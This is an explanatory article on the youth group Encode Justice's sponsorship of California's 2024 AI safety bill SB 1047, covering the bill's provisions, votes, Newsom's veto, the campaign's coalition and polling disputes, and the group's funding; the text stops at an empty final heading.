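# Encode Justice and California's SB 1047: the 2024 youth campaign, its funding and the spending against it

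## SB 1047 and what it means to sponsor a California bill

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and put safeguards in place. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Three outside organisations, including the youth group Encode Justice, were the bill's sponsors, a term with a specific meaning in the California Legislature.

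Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, while she was a high school student in San Jose. She first campaigned against Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail across California with algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Voters rejected it. The group then took up other uses of algorithms in policing and criminal justice, and later disinformation and job loss. By 2024 it was also working on AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It has since shortened its name to Encode.

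### What the bill required

Most of SB 1047 applied only to a "covered model". Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports the final thresholds as 10^26 computing operations and $100 million for training. The bill also covered companies that spent $10 million or more modifying such a model. Its duties were meant for the next generation of systems. No model then in existence was large enough to be covered, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours, which went through the text in August 2024.

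The official digest, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, gives the clearest account of those duties. Before training began, a developer needed a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety and security protocol. The developer had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and let the state Attorney General see it. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, and companies that rent out large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

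The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March version, lists the routes to such harm that the bill covered: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other threats of comparable severity. Wiener's office was still describing the bill in much the same terms in late August. The bill did not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or lost jobs, which make up much of the ordinary politics of AI.

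The bill's liability provisions were narrower than its reputation suggested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the Attorney General could have sued a developer if a model under the developer's direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The shutdown duty was also limited to models under the developer's direct control, so developers would not have had to be able to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. The standard was "reasonable care", a term from existing negligence law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, told 80,000 Hours that companies could already face negligence suits over a catastrophe and that the bill was partly a reminder of this. He also pointed out that it did not include a licensing regime, strict liability (liability without fault) or government testing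 of models.

The bill also barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who had reasonable cause to report violations or unreasonable risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups that cannot afford the computing power that large companies buy. The final text only called for a consortium to draw up a framework for the cluster, and even that depended on the Legislature funding it in a budget.

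The Legislature amended SB 1047 many times, and one change bears on who supported the bill. Earlier versions set up a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, doubted that California could run such a body well. It offered to support the bill if the Division was removed and other changes were made, and Calvin stressed that it made this offer as a neutral party, not an opponent. In August the Legislature removed the Division and had developers report to the Attorney General instead, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show. Calvin noted that the state's budget deficit was another reason for the cut. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the fight relies on anonymous sources in the bill's camp, counts Anthropic as a supporter from then on. That may slightly overstate the company's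 position, since Calvin thought on 19 August that it might well stop at something positive but short of full support.

### Sponsors, authors and supporters

The legislator whose name is on a bill is called its sponsor in Congress but its author in California. A California bill's sponsor is whoever brought that legislator the idea or the language, as Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. The California Board of Psychology's glossary, *Definitions of Common Terms* (2018), defines a sponsor as the "private individual or group who developed a piece of legislation" and who advocates its passage.

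A coauthor is a member of either house who adds his or her name to the bill by amendment. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* notes that this usually indicates support. SB 1047's three coauthors were Senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern. National bill-tracking sites blur the distinction between coauthors and sponsors. FastDemocracy, for instance, lists Stern, but not Encode Justice, under the heading "Sponsors".

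Other organisations only register support, by sending the committee a letter or giving their name at a hearing, and the committee's staff record the position. These organisations need not have helped write the bill. Many registered support for SB 1047, including the service workers' union SEIU, the Latino Community Foundation and the AI startups Imbue and Notion. In its analysis for the hearing of 2 April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee named three co-sponsors first, then separately listed the technology companies and labour organisations in support and the industry associations against.

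SB 1047 does not quite fit the usual definition, because the idea came from the legislator. Wiener had been going to gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and entrepreneurs talked about the risks of AI. He then published an "intent bill", a statement of aims without the operative detail, and looked for organisations to help him fill it in. This account comes from Calvin, who was there. So the sponsors developed a bill whose direction Wiener had already chosen. Calvin also described the senator as "very deeply in the details", which suggests that the three groups did not simply write the text and hand it over.

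### The three sponsors

Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, which names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund can be loosely associated with expertise, Economic Security California with the public computing cluster, and Encode Justice with young people, but the quality of the evidence differs for each.

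The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation that works on large-scale AI risks. Its legal contribution is documented, at least in outline. Calvin was its senior policy counsel, and 80,000 Hours introduced him as having helped to shape the bill. Its technical contribution is more of an inference, though a reasonable one given the parent organisation's work. Astral Codex Ten credits the group with "much-needed technical expertise", but the blogger prefaces the remark with "I imagine".

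Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a national organisation that campaigns on economic power. The best evidence of its priority is its own press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), which leads with CalCompute and puts safety testing second. This leaves little doubt that CalCompute was the group's priority, but it is less certain that the group invented it. Astral Codex Ten reports that it did, and that "apparently" someone struck a deal to combine the group's wish list with the safety provisions, but this account is second-hand and hedged.

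Encode Justice's contribution is the hardest to identify in the bill's text. In the February announcement, Revanur welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" but didn't point to a provision. Calvin credited all three groups together with putting "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions, which suggests that Encode Justice did more than lend its name. But nothing in the final bill is about young people in the way that CalCompute is about public access to computing. The group's distinctive contribution as a source of youth and public support has to be inferred mostly from its work on open letters, endorsements and lobbying.

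### From introduction to veto

The official history of the bill gives these dates and votes.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
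| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agreement to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Delivery to the governor | |
| 29 September | Veto | |

Other figures for the last two floor votes are widely reported. For the Assembly, Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49–15, CalMatters (2024) gives 48–15 and LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* gives 41–9. The correct count is 48–16, because the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the members who voted each way by name. The lower counts probably come from an unfinished tally, as 41 is a bare majority in the 80-member Assembly. For the Senate, the official history gives 30–9, but the presiding senator announces 29–9 in the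 transcript of the session, CalMatters' *Senate Floor*. One senator's aye was presumably added to the record after the announcement.

None of these discrepancies affects the outcome. The table shows that Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although Wiener told the chamber that the Assembly's amendments had "significantly narrowed" what it asked of developers. Calvin had noticed the same pattern ten days earlier, with opposition growing louder as the bill changed to meet objections. He thought many opponents cared less about the details of SB 1047 than about stopping the first law of its kind before other states copied it. He was a party to the dispute, but the votes are at least consistent with his explanation.

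The California Legislature could have overridden the veto of SB 1047 with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not. In the Assembly, an override would have required 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

### Newsom's reason and the supporters' reply

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only law might well be warranted. He objected to the bill's threshold because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill held large systems to strict standards even when they were doing something basic, and took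 no account of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Supporters found the first complaint exasperating because the threshold was there to spare small developers. Wiener's office had said on introducing the bill that its duties would not fall on startups with less potent models, and opponents had spent months demanding guarantees on this point. Astral Codex Ten said that nobody had opposed SB 1047 for being too easy on small models, and that a veto on those grounds left the large models unregulated as well. It considered the stated reason a pretext and blamed the governor's wealthy allies, which is a separate claim about access. The blog also rejected the suggestion that the state should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models, saying this would fail in the case the bill was written for. It argued that a terrorist who adapts a powerful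 model to make a weapon will not comply with California's rules on applications, so the original developer has to provide the safeguard.

Another supporter, thezvi, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the strict standards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

The supporters argued better about motive and consistency, but they did less to answer the factual part of Newsom's objection. Protecting startups explains why the threshold was in the bill, but it does not show that a model costing $50 million to train is safe. Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, and he did not mention a provision that partly met his own demand for adaptability. The final text would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier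 Models. Newsom mentioned the Board in his message, but not this power.

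## How Encode Justice campaigned, and with whom

Encode Justice campaigned for SB 1047 from the bill's first committee hearing in April 2024 until the veto in September. Some of this work was private. Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that co-sponsors were "in the room" for many of the negotiations over the bill's details, though she credited Wiener with steering them. The public work consisted of testimony, articles and letters, most of it under the name of Revanur or Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs.

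### Hearings and press work

On 2 April Revanur and Nathan Calvin were the two main witnesses for the bill before the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the CalMatters transcript, Revanur introduces herself as the 19-year-old leader of a global youth movement and asks the senators to pass the bill. She argued more from her generation's experience than on technical grounds, saying that society had failed to rein in social media and that she had seen her peers suffer addiction and worse. She said a few AI companies were now reshaping the future her generation would inherit. Her examples were two OpenAI products, a video generator and a voice-cloning model, which have little to do with the mass-casualty harms in the bill. Calvin covered those harms and the endorsements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

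Her testimony may have persuaded one senator to abstain rather than vote no. "All eyes are on California," she told the committee. Senator Roger Niello said he could not support the bill as it stood, and he doubted that one state could prevent the harms if nobody else acted. But he repeated her remark and said he was not voting no because a California law might guide others.

Revanur testified again on 18 June, before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, according to CalMatters' log of her appearances, *Sneha Revanur*. The committee's staff had been friendly to the bill, calling its requirements "not onerous" in their analysis. The committee passed the bill with no votes against it, but *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows that at least three members, including the vice chair, did not vote.

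Gandhi did much of the press work. In July he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had not expected such a large counter-offensive from the opposition, because the group tried to stick to "super-reasonable issues". In August he addressed lawmakers and the governor in an opinion article, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* (Gandhi, 2024). He rejected the idea that they had to choose between innovation and safety and, like Revanur, argued that the generation that will live with the results should have a say.

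### The House Democrats' letter and Gandhi's reply

On 15 August eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the request a rare move into state politics. The eight were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued her own statement against the bill the next day.

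Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, organised the letter. She had already sent Wiener her objections on 7 August, in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. A sentence about companies leaving the state, which Gandhi quotes from the second letter, appears almost word for word in the first.

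Gandhi replied to the eight and to Pelosi the following week in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*, on the campaign's website. He asked them to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill.

Lofgren had written that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. She said developers had no standardised tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that society cannot wait for perfect information, that the bill required only reasonable care, and that leading developers had already promised the White House to do such testing. He added that the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory and that NIST had published some in July. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that supporters commonly made the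 point about existing promises.

The appeal to reasonable care is a good answer to Lofgren's complaint that nobody knows how reliable the tests are, because that standard judges a developer by what a careful company could do with the tests available. The promises are weaker evidence, since a company can promise to test a model for help with bioweapons without knowing how reliable the test is, and a guidance document does not settle that problem either.

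She next argued that companies would stop releasing open-source models, which other people can download and modify, if the original developer was liable for what strangers did with them. She added that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off. Gandhi rebutted the second claim by noting that the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control. He answered the first by pointing out that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model took over responsibility for it. That helps the original developer when a large company modifies the model, but a criminal would probably spend far less, and the original developer would then remain responsible for having taken reasonable care. Supporters of the bill wanted this, so Gandhi went too far in calling the objection simply inaccurate. The Carnegie Endowment described the debate over open models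 as neither simple nor binary.

Gandhi responded to the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California by arguing that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. To escape it, a developer would have to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. Researchers at leading AI companies also told Lovely that talk of an exodus was nonsense. Gandhi's argument is more convincing about headquarters than about withheld products. Lofgren's earlier letter cited Meta, which had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe, though it continued to operate there.

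Lofgren also thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Gandhi agreed that SB 1047 did not address those harms but said that other laws should, and Encode Justice was working on several of them, which fairly answers the charge of neglect. To show that catastrophe was more than hypothetical, he cited research in which AI systems had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons and GPT-4 had shown rudimentary hacking ability. This research showed what AI systems could do, but Lofgren had asked for evidence of harm. They disagreed about how much proof a legislature needs before it acts, and neither of them fully argued that question in their letters.

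Gandhi's strongest argument was about the role of Congress. He wrote that the members could pass a federal law overriding California's if they wanted one national rule, but that Congress had failed for years to legislate on data privacy, social media or net neutrality. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress was "moving", but she did not name an equivalent bill.

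Gandhi finished by telling the members that 77% of likely California voters supported the bill, but he did not give a source. Lovely reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice's fellow sponsor, had commissioned a poll in May with that result.

### September and the final appeal

After the Legislature passed the bill, the campaign had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. The SB 1047 coalition's website gave supporters a sample message asking him to sign, with blanks for their name and town. On the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a release titled *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It reports more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 signatures on a petition run by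 another group, Accountable Tech. It also lists over 100 youth leaders among the bill's supporters, which is the main published evidence of student organising. The release does not break down the calls, so it is unclear how many came from students or from Encode Justice's members.

Revanur made her last appeal in an article with Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor and board member of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The text is on Encode's *In the News* page. They asked Newsom to sign the bill by the deadline of 30 September and compared it to the testing of electric cars, whose batteries can explode. They noted that OpenAI had just rated a new system a "medium" risk for helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its previous one. Newsom had recently signed two bills protecting performers' digital likenesses. Revanur and George called those bills important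 but said they did nothing about the risks SB 1047 addressed.

### What "youth-led" meant

Astral Codex Ten quotes a description of Encode Justice as "a mass movement of a thousand young people across every inhabited continent". An interview on Encode's press page gives 900 members in 30 countries. The group started with 20 or 30, many of them from Revanur's school or its neighbours. These figures cover the whole organisation, while the public documents on SB 1047 name Revanur and Gandhi. Others presumably helped, and the 100 youth leaders lent their names, but nothing published shows hundreds of members working on the bill.

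The label therefore fits the group's leadership better than its campaign. Revanur was a teenager and Gandhi wrote as a member of her generation, but they testified, negotiated, published and gathered endorsements as any advocacy group in Sacramento does.

Revanur later told 80,000 Hours that it was "really hard" to turn the energy of unpaid high school and college students into political results. The group could get many people to call their member of Congress, but this did not produce the outcomes it wanted. She also did not feel able to speak for everyone, because people's views on AI are so varied and often so unformed. Encode later brought together organisations that already had firm views and let them speak for themselves. It did so in a letter supporting the successor bill, SB 53, with about twenty other groups, many of them concerned with children's safety (Encode AI, 2025).

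Her caution about speaking for others applies to young people too. A July 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI, 2024), a think tank that favours regulation, found that support for SB 1047 was nearly the same among Californians aged 18 to 44 (60%) and those over 65 (59%).

### The coalition and the dispute over it

Looking back on SB 1047, Revanur recalled "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" and coordinating letters of support. Members of the resulting coalition supported the bill for different reasons.

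Some of the bill's support came from fear of catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund existed because of that fear, and the Future of Life Institute, which was also concerned with large-scale risks, backed the bill from the first hearing. According to the sponsors' release, supporters included over 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. In their letter, the employees warned of wider access to biological weapons and of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, concerns that closely matched the text of the bill.

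Other supporters cared more about the power of the technology industry. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the influence of "deep pocketed" companies. ParentsTogether Action (2024) told Newsom that parents were always scrambling to catch up with new threats to their children, such as social media. The unions that backed the bill included SEIU, the grocery workers' UFCW, the Iron Workers and SAG-AFTRA. SAG-AFTRA's letter, quoted in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), cited deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses, neither of which SB 1047 dealt with.

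Not every group that wanted regulation was satisfied. In *California SB 1047*, written for the Transparency Coalition, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) said the August amendments had turned a watchdog into a lapdog, because the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before harm occurred. That overstates the change, since the final bill still allowed a suit over an imminent threat. They hoped lawmakers would build on the bill if it became law, but feared lawmakers would instead treat AI regulation as finished.

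The sharpest dispute about these alliances concerned the actors. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of the bill, wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA to support it. His claim refers to an open letter of 24 September asking Newsom to sign the bill. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports over 125 signatories, including Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes. Many were SAG-AFTRA members, including the union's president and 12 members of its national board, but others were directors and producers. An anonymous source in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories wrote the letter, and the article does not credit Encode Justice with organising it. Revanur's recollection and her article with George make it likely that the group played a large role, but Ball stated his claim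 more firmly than the evidence supports.

Ball objected mainly to these actors' motives. He wrote that they knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they would support anything that "hurts AI". He feared that the AI safety movement would become one more left-wing cause. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller proposals on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, which he thought the two sides could agree on.

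Ball had some evidence. The comedian Adam Conover, urging Newsom to sign, called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff", but said the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks. The actors' letter, however, is quite different from the union's. It describes SB 1047 as a bill to protect everyone, not just artists, and repeats the AI employees' warning about weapons and cyberattacks. George compared Hinton to Oppenheimer. Nobody surveyed the other signatories, so Ball's description of them as a group is a guess. The sponsors had also never asked people to agree on the most extreme scenarios. Calvin told KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support the bill without finding an AI takeover plausible, because hackers and bioweapons were reason enough.

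Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, conceded that the union's letter sounded like support for any bill against AI. He replied to Ball that coalitions do not require perfect agreement, citing the wartime alliance against the Nazis. He also thought the fight had made people on the left more willing to listen to AI safety advocates, whom they had suspected of working for the technology companies. As for smaller proposals, he argued that SB 1047 had already been watered down and the industry had ignored the concessions. He said Ball needed to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill.

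Alexander is right that an ally's motives do not spoil a good bill, but his analogy with the Second World War does not answer Ball's question about what the movement would campaign for next, once it owed favours to actors and unions. Revanur later came closer to answering it when she said that Encode keeps "bright lines" about what it will support, and that Calvin, who now works there, checks partners' child-safety bills for their effect on free speech. Ball's suggestion of a narrower bill is also supported by the passage in 2025 of SB 53, which was built around transparency and whistleblower protection, though Revanur would reply that SB 1047 made that law possible.

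### Polls and registered positions

Both sides said the public supported them, and each had a poll to back the claim. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a survey by the firm Bold Decision, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). A month later, Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a set of poll questions together so that neither side could call them rigged. The results are in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

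| | Chamber of Commerce poll | AIPI and Ball's joint poll |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | 9–12 August | 13–14 September |
| Sample | 1,005 likely California voters, online | 1,018 likely California voters, online |
| Description of the bill | A new state agency would determine how developers can build AI models; small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" | Developers of large models would need safety protocols, audits and certification; a new state board would regulate the models and the Attorney General could sue |
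| Arguments given | Against: companies might leave, taking investment and jobs | Against: harm to open-source AI and more concentrated power. For: protection from cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Support | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 25% |

The Chamber's question is nearly worthless as a measure of opinion on SB 1047. The Chamber gave respondents no argument for the bill and told them that small startups could face fines, although the bill applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The reference to a new agency was more defensible, because the Legislature had not yet removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. Even with this wording, fewer than half the respondents opposed the bill.

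The joint poll is much better, but 62% is the most favourable of its headline numbers. When respondents heard a fuller set of arguments, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they heard who was on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. Most respondents probably first learned of the bill from the questionnaire, so their support was real but shallow. AIPI's own polls, which found 59% support in July and 65% in early August, are consistent with this.

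Among organisations, however, opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The article reports that more than 150 organisations and individuals came out against the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had activated their network of AI companies.

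His explanation is partisan but plausible, and it helps to reconcile the tally with the polls. A company that expects a law to cost it money has more reason to write to the Legislature than a voter who mildly favours the law. The tally also counts each organisation once, whether it is SEIU, with nearly two million members, or a startup with a handful of employees. A count made for the Legislature's votes in August would also have missed the actors, who wrote to Newsom only in the week before his decision.

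## Who paid for Encode Justice

Encode Justice's known donors were foundations and individuals, most of them interested in young people and technology or in the risks of AI. None is on record as paying specifically for the group's work on SB 1047. The amounts they gave are harder to establish than their names, partly because another organisation held the group's money.

### A project inside another organisation

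Encode Justice had a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and manages money for a project that has no legal status of its own. Fiscal sponsorship is unrelated to sponsoring a bill. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, described Encode Justice in 2023 as a project of Future Incubator. Future Incubator was a sponsorship programme run by March On, a progressive advocacy group, and its youth arm, Future Coalition. The programme had more than 20 projects, according to March On's 2021 tax return, excerpted on Intellispect. An associated charity, the March On Foundation, also received money for Encode Justice. The foundation charges projects an 8% fee, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *March On Foundation*.

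The two organisations were subject to different lobbying rules. The foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A charity may lobby, but not as a substantial part of its work. It can instead choose a fixed scale, which lets it spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year. March On was a social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), according to ProPublica's *March On*. Such a group may lobby without limit for its stated purpose, but its donors normally get no deduction.

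The lobbying limit on charities applies to the sponsor as a whole, so one project can lobby heavily if the others do not. The March On Foundation spent about $4.7 million in 2023, according to the tax return reproduced by Siviq. On the fixed scale, a charity of that size could have spent roughly $380,000 on lobbying. It reported no lobbying that year, but SB 1047 did not yet exist.

Fiscal sponsorship also makes the money hard to trace. A sponsored project normally files no tax return, so its income and salaries are included in the sponsor's totals. The foundation's 2023 return lists a single large grant of $4,374,023 to March On for "various youth-led and grassroot organizations", but doesn't show Encode Justice's share. Grantable, a website that compiles tax data, lists $25,000 from the Future of Life Institute to March On in 2024 for AI advocacy, without naming a project.

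A grant recommended in the second half of 2024 was still payable to the March On Foundation, but a 2025 grant from the same funder was payable to Encode AI Corporation, the group's own legal entity. The corporation had registered to lobby in Washington by March 2025. March On, meanwhile, was running out of money, with total assets of $596 on its 2025 return, according to Grantable.

Congress.wiki describes Encode AI Corporation as a 501(c)(4). This is probably right, because Encode gave $10,000 to a Utah legislator's campaign in January 2026, and charities may not make campaign donations. But in February 2025 Encode won a grant from a fund that supports groups eligible for charitable money, so it probably still had some way to receive such money.

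### The grants and their dates

Encode's *Donate* page names seven institutional funders but not the amounts they gave, which have to come from the funders themselves or from tax documents. The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which pools money from several foundations, supported the group twice. Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023) and the fund's own *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025) announced this support. The Future of Life Institute disclosed its grant in *Encode* (2025).

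The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It published its recommendations in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Two further amounts come from the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, which cites tax documents from 2024.

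| Funder | Amount | Date on record | Purpose | Available before the veto? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omidyar Network | Unpublished | 2023 or earlier | Not stated | Yes | InfluenceWatch |
| Youth Power Fund, first grant | A share of $2 million among 26 groups | August 2023 | Youth advocacy on technology | Yes | Hopelab |
| Heising-Simons Action Fund | $100,000 | 2023 | The Encode Justice project | Yes | Grantable |
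| Hopelab | $125,000 | 2024 tax documents | Not stated | Possibly | Washington Examiner |
| Heising-Simons Foundation | $100,000 | 2024 tax documents | Not stated | Possibly | Washington Examiner |
| Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | 2024 programme, published February 2025 | General support | Possibly | Future of Life Institute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, early payment | $10,000 | Mid-2024 | General support | Probably | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
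| Survival and Flourishing Fund, remainder | $40,000 | Late 2024 | General support | No | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Youth Power Fund, second grant | $50,000 to $125,000 | February 2025 | One-year grant | No | Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $516,000 | 2025 | General support | No | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Revanur told Politico in 2023 that Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, was Encode Justice's main early funder. InfluenceWatch also lists America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations as early supporters but gives no amounts.

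Some of this money may appear in the table twice. Hopelab backs the Youth Power Fund, and its $125,000 equals the fund's maximum award. Encode's list of donors includes the fund but not Hopelab, which would be consistent with Hopelab having paid out the fund's grant. Nothing confirms this, but adding the two amounts would be unwise. The Archewell Foundation, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex's charity, is on Encode's list and also backs the fund, so it may not have made a separate grant either.

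The two Heising-Simons entries could be two grants or two descriptions of one. The Action Fund gave $100,000 to March On in 2023, and the Examiner attributes $100,000 to the foundation in documents from 2024.

The largest grant that might have helped the campaign was $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *2024 Grants* lists it among that year's awards, but no payment date is public. The institute could have paid it while the bill was before the Legislature or in the three months after the veto.

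The smaller figure that the Survival and Flourishing Fund prints in brackets is a "Speculation Grant", an advance made before the main round finishes. The fund deducts the advance from the final recommendation when the recommendation is larger, so Encode Justice's entry of "$50,000 ($10,000)" means $50,000 in total, not $60,000. A group needed its advance approved by 17 July to qualify for the round, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024). Payment usually took three weeks to three months, so the $10,000 probably arrived before the veto on 29 September, but it could have come as late as mid-October. The fund announced the full recommendation after the veto.

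Only the 2023 Heising-Simons grant has both a published amount and a date clearly before the veto. If every grant marked "possibly" or "probably" also arrived before the veto, and none is a duplicate, the total is just under $600,000. The true total could be higher, because this figure excludes the unpublished sums from Omidyar Network and the Youth Power Fund's first round. But Encode Justice presumably spent some of its 2023 money before Wiener introduced the bill.

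### Grants to a fellow sponsor

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's recommended total in the same 2024 round was $1,621,000, about 32 times Encode Justice's. Its advances came to $1,120,000, compared with $10,000 for Encode Justice, and only the advances could plausibly have been spent on SB 1047. On this evidence, Encode Justice had far less money to spend on the bill, whatever its share of the public campaigning.

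Twelve evaluators advised Tallinn in that round. The six on the Main Track recommended $1,508,000 for the Action Fund and nothing for Encode Justice. Encode Justice's money came from the Freedom Track, whose evaluators looked for work protecting individual liberties, and from a calculation that averaged all the evaluators' preferences. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten sat on the Main Track and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, on the Freedom Track. Both were prominent defenders of the bill and were also advising a donor to two of its sponsors. Their individual recommendations are not public.

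By 2025 the gap had narrowed. The fund recommended $772,000 for the Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, including an advance of $234,000. Encode's tenfold increase came too late to count as funding for the SB 1047 campaign.

### General support and money for the bill

No grant specifically for SB 1047 is on record. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund described their grants as general support, and the 2023 Heising-Simons grant was for Encode Justice as a project. The group could spend this money on the bill, other legislation, educational work or rent.

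The absence of a dedicated grant is weak evidence of what donors wanted. US private foundations face a penalty tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying, but they may give a charity general support and let it decide how much to lobby. A foundation that cared only about SB 1047 would therefore have had good reason to call its grant general support, and it would be impossible to tell from the records whether it had even heard of the bill.

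### The donation rule

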